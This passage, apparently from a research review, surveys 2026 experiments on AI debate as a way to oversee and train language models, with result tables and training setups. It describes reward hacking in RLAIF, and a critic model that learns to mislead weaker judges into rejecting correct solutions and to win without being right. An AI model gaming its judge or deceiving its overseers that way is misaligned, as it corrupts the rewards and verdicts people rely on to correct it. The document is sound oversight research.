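| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
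| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The first five rows are the pairings that the researchers had tested by May 2026. Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of them and made no significant difference in the other two. When the judge for the larger Qwen pair had a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and debate's lead fell to about 7 points.

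In the successful pairings, debate mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions, which is what matters most for training.

In maths, debate beat open consultancy significantly with two of the three pairs. The last column shows how judges did when they saw a solution but heard no further defence of it. Compared with that baseline, only the larger Qwen pair gained from debate, by about 5 points. With the other two pairs, much of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy arose because the consultants' extra speeches persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions.

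### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the May experiments, judges in the three successful pairings checked the work themselves in most of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less often once a critic had spoken.

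This condition is a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing results for only five pairings, so those results can't also be used to test it. In the June update, the gpt-oss pair failed on code and succeeded on maths, so the outcome can't depend on the models alone.

The same update casts doubt on how much checking even the good judges do. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop probably comes from harder questions, on which critics make more mistakes. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, a critic trying to mislead the judge could easily succeed.

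Julian Michael, whose team ran the 2023 human trials, raised two objections in the comments. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate just because a critic makes the judge accept fewer answers. The researchers checked this for the larger Qwen pair on code by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. The random judges' scores differed by about one point, compared with 14 for the real judges. Debate also kept a significant advantage in all five successful pairings on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected.

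His other objection, which is harder to answer, was that with a critic free to agree, the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Researchers test debate for oversight to find out what happens when a capable model tries to fool the judge, and no model was trying to do that here.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial and say they want to train models in it as well as in the zero-sum version. They plan to reward one debater at the other's expense when the two disagree. When the two agree, neither would be rewarded, and both would be penalized if their answer was wrong. But applying that penalty requires knowing that the shared answer is wrong, so two debaters who agreed on a falsehood would escape it on questions with no answer key. Irving and colleagues rejected a joint reward for honesty for a similar reason.

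### Training the proposer and critic together

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on debates in which it wrote its own solutions. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward comes from the verdicts of another model, the judge. The main weakness of RLAIF is reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

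The experiment used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started with slightly lower accuracy than that and soon exceeded it.

1. As Alice, the model reasons privately and writes a solution.
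2. As Bob, the same model reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour. Bob's is 1 − *r*.
5. Training updates the shared model from both roles.

Training does not change the judge, and no reward depends on the answer key. To train a turn, the software keeps everything before it fixed, samples several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each one to the end. The model then learns from the differences in reward.

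Alice wrote the only candidate answer. Bob's reward fixed his side against it, although his prompt in most runs left his side open. That prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. But he earned nothing if he confirmed a solution and all eight verdicts went to Alice, whereas a critique that turned two of the eight against her earned him 0.25. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved the same way as a version whose prompt told him never to suggest that the solution was correct.

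Kenton and colleagues also tried letting Bob argue either side. They used the answer key to reward him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was, but he improved only slowly. He seems to have been able to spot errors, since he learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded only for that. They suspect he improved slowly because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. This version would be of little use for actual training anyway, since anyone with an answer key could reward Alice directly.

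### What debate training achieved

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the judge read her solution without any critique. In the other, an automatic check against the answer key replaced the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. The table shows the best accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
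| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, but the gap is only 4.7 percentage points. The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with debate and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

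They put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas with debate her accuracy stayed near its best. On a task with no answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than you would expect from two extra points.

In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give a wrong final answer. Her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the same peak as before, because she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem. A model assigned a wrong answer to defend can't switch to the right one. Kenton and colleagues call the prompting test mild, since a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

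Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the reply kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and Alice's answers more accurate. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but they measured verdicts without training, and the benefit here appeared during training.

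### An advocate instead of an honest opponent

Both debaters sometimes learned to win without being right, but the critic, Bob, was the greater problem. In early trials with no limit on critique length, Bob soon won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the training stable but may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. They think a model will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still describes such exploitation as an open challenge.

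Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can against Alice's solution, whether or not it is correct. They would still consider the debate to be working as intended if he lied, because only Alice's first answer matters. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had given lawyers as an example of what their debaters would not have to be like.

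The change is easier to defend if Bob is discarded after training, but in this experiment Alice and Bob are one model with two prompts. The model that keeps Alice's skill at solving problems therefore also keeps whatever Bob learned about misleading a judge. Separate models would avoid this but would need twice the memory. The experiment measured accuracy on maths and gives no evidence about whether what Bob learned affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

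### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose related work Kenton and colleagues discuss, got a stranger combination of results. They also used proposer-critic debate on maths, with the open model Qwen3-30B as both debaters and a weaker model as the judge. The proposer wrote its own solution, and the critic was always rewarded for getting the judge to reject it. The comparisons were again training without a critic and training with the answer key.

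With the weaker judge, the proposer's final accuracy was between those two. But the judge became less accurate during training because the critic learned to persuade it to reject correct solutions. When Wells and colleagues used a judge as capable as the debaters, debate no longer had a clear advantage. These results come from single training runs, and the model could solve most of the problems before training, so they are a weak basis for comparing methods.

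A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because it has a reason to be right as long as the judge is more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one. Suppose that after hearing the critic, the judge accepts half of all right solutions and a tenth of wrong ones. This judge makes many mistakes, but a right solution is still 40 percentage points more likely to earn the reward. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

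This is another reason judge accuracy, the main measure in the experiments with assigned sides, poorly predicts what training will do when a debater writes its own answer.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, and it can be hard to tell why one failed. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment therefore used selection to imitate training. The proposer writes its own solutions, while the critic's prompt fixes its side and forbids it to concede.

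1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is right.
3. For each solution, the researchers work out how the judge would rate it if the critic drew *m* critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
4. They then work out which solution a proposer would submit if it drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest rating from step 3.
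5. The answer key shows how often that solution is right.

Raising *n* makes the proposer stronger, and raising *m* makes the critic stronger. Nobody has to redraw anything, because the chance of each choice follows from its rank. If *N* solutions are ranked from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best, the proposer submits the one ranked *k* with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-rated one has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Khan and colleagues had also used best-of-N selection, but only to choose arguments for answers that came from a dataset.

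The main experiment covered 28 questions, including programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Including replies from the proposer, each question took more than 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500.

With no critic, choosing solutions by the judge's rating raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as the chosen solutions became more convincing. Adding a critic generally helped, and on the programming problems and proofs it counteracted the judge's errors. Adding a reply by the proposer helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The gains on the programming problems and puzzles weren't simply due to the extra text, because a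 proposer given a similar amount of extra thinking did worse than debate.

Making the critic stronger by having it choose the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than use a single critique at random, made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy.

### Does the opponent have to improve?

The 2018 proposal relied on self-play to keep strengthening the opponent, but Arcadia Alignment's result suggests that an ordinary critic that never improves may provide most of the benefit. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's ratings over extra critiques helped a lot. Using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply.

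A critique can be more damaging without being more accurate, as one published example shows. The problem asks how many moves, on average, a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of *M* points each, starting from the centre. The proposer's formula gives 6 for two arms of one point each. A weak critic also calculated 6 for this case, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critic claimed that the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. The strong critic was right that the formula fails, but it persuaded the judge with a wrong number.

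The null result isn't conclusive. Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect small benefits from a stronger critic, and that the questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter. On five of ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped, mostly by finding an input on which the program failed. The critics also had no private space to think. They sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge might no longer trust them.

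In DeepMind's training experiments, by contrast, when Kenton and colleagues used critics that didn't learn, debate did no better than training Alice without a critic, or did worse. They concluded that training Bob alongside Alice was essential, but these trials were preliminary and they give no figures.

The two findings may be compatible. Selection treats every question separately, so a proposer can't reuse a trick that worked on an earlier question. A model in training is trained against the same critic thousands of times and can learn what that critic tends to miss. An opponent that also learns might matter only during training, and Arcadia Alignment recognises this as a limit of its method.

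Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters lose the ability to catch lies. They had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training debate each other. Bob seemed to improve during roughly the first quarter of training and Alice during the first 40%, with no clear cycling afterwards. But about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak, so Bob always had mistakes to practise on.
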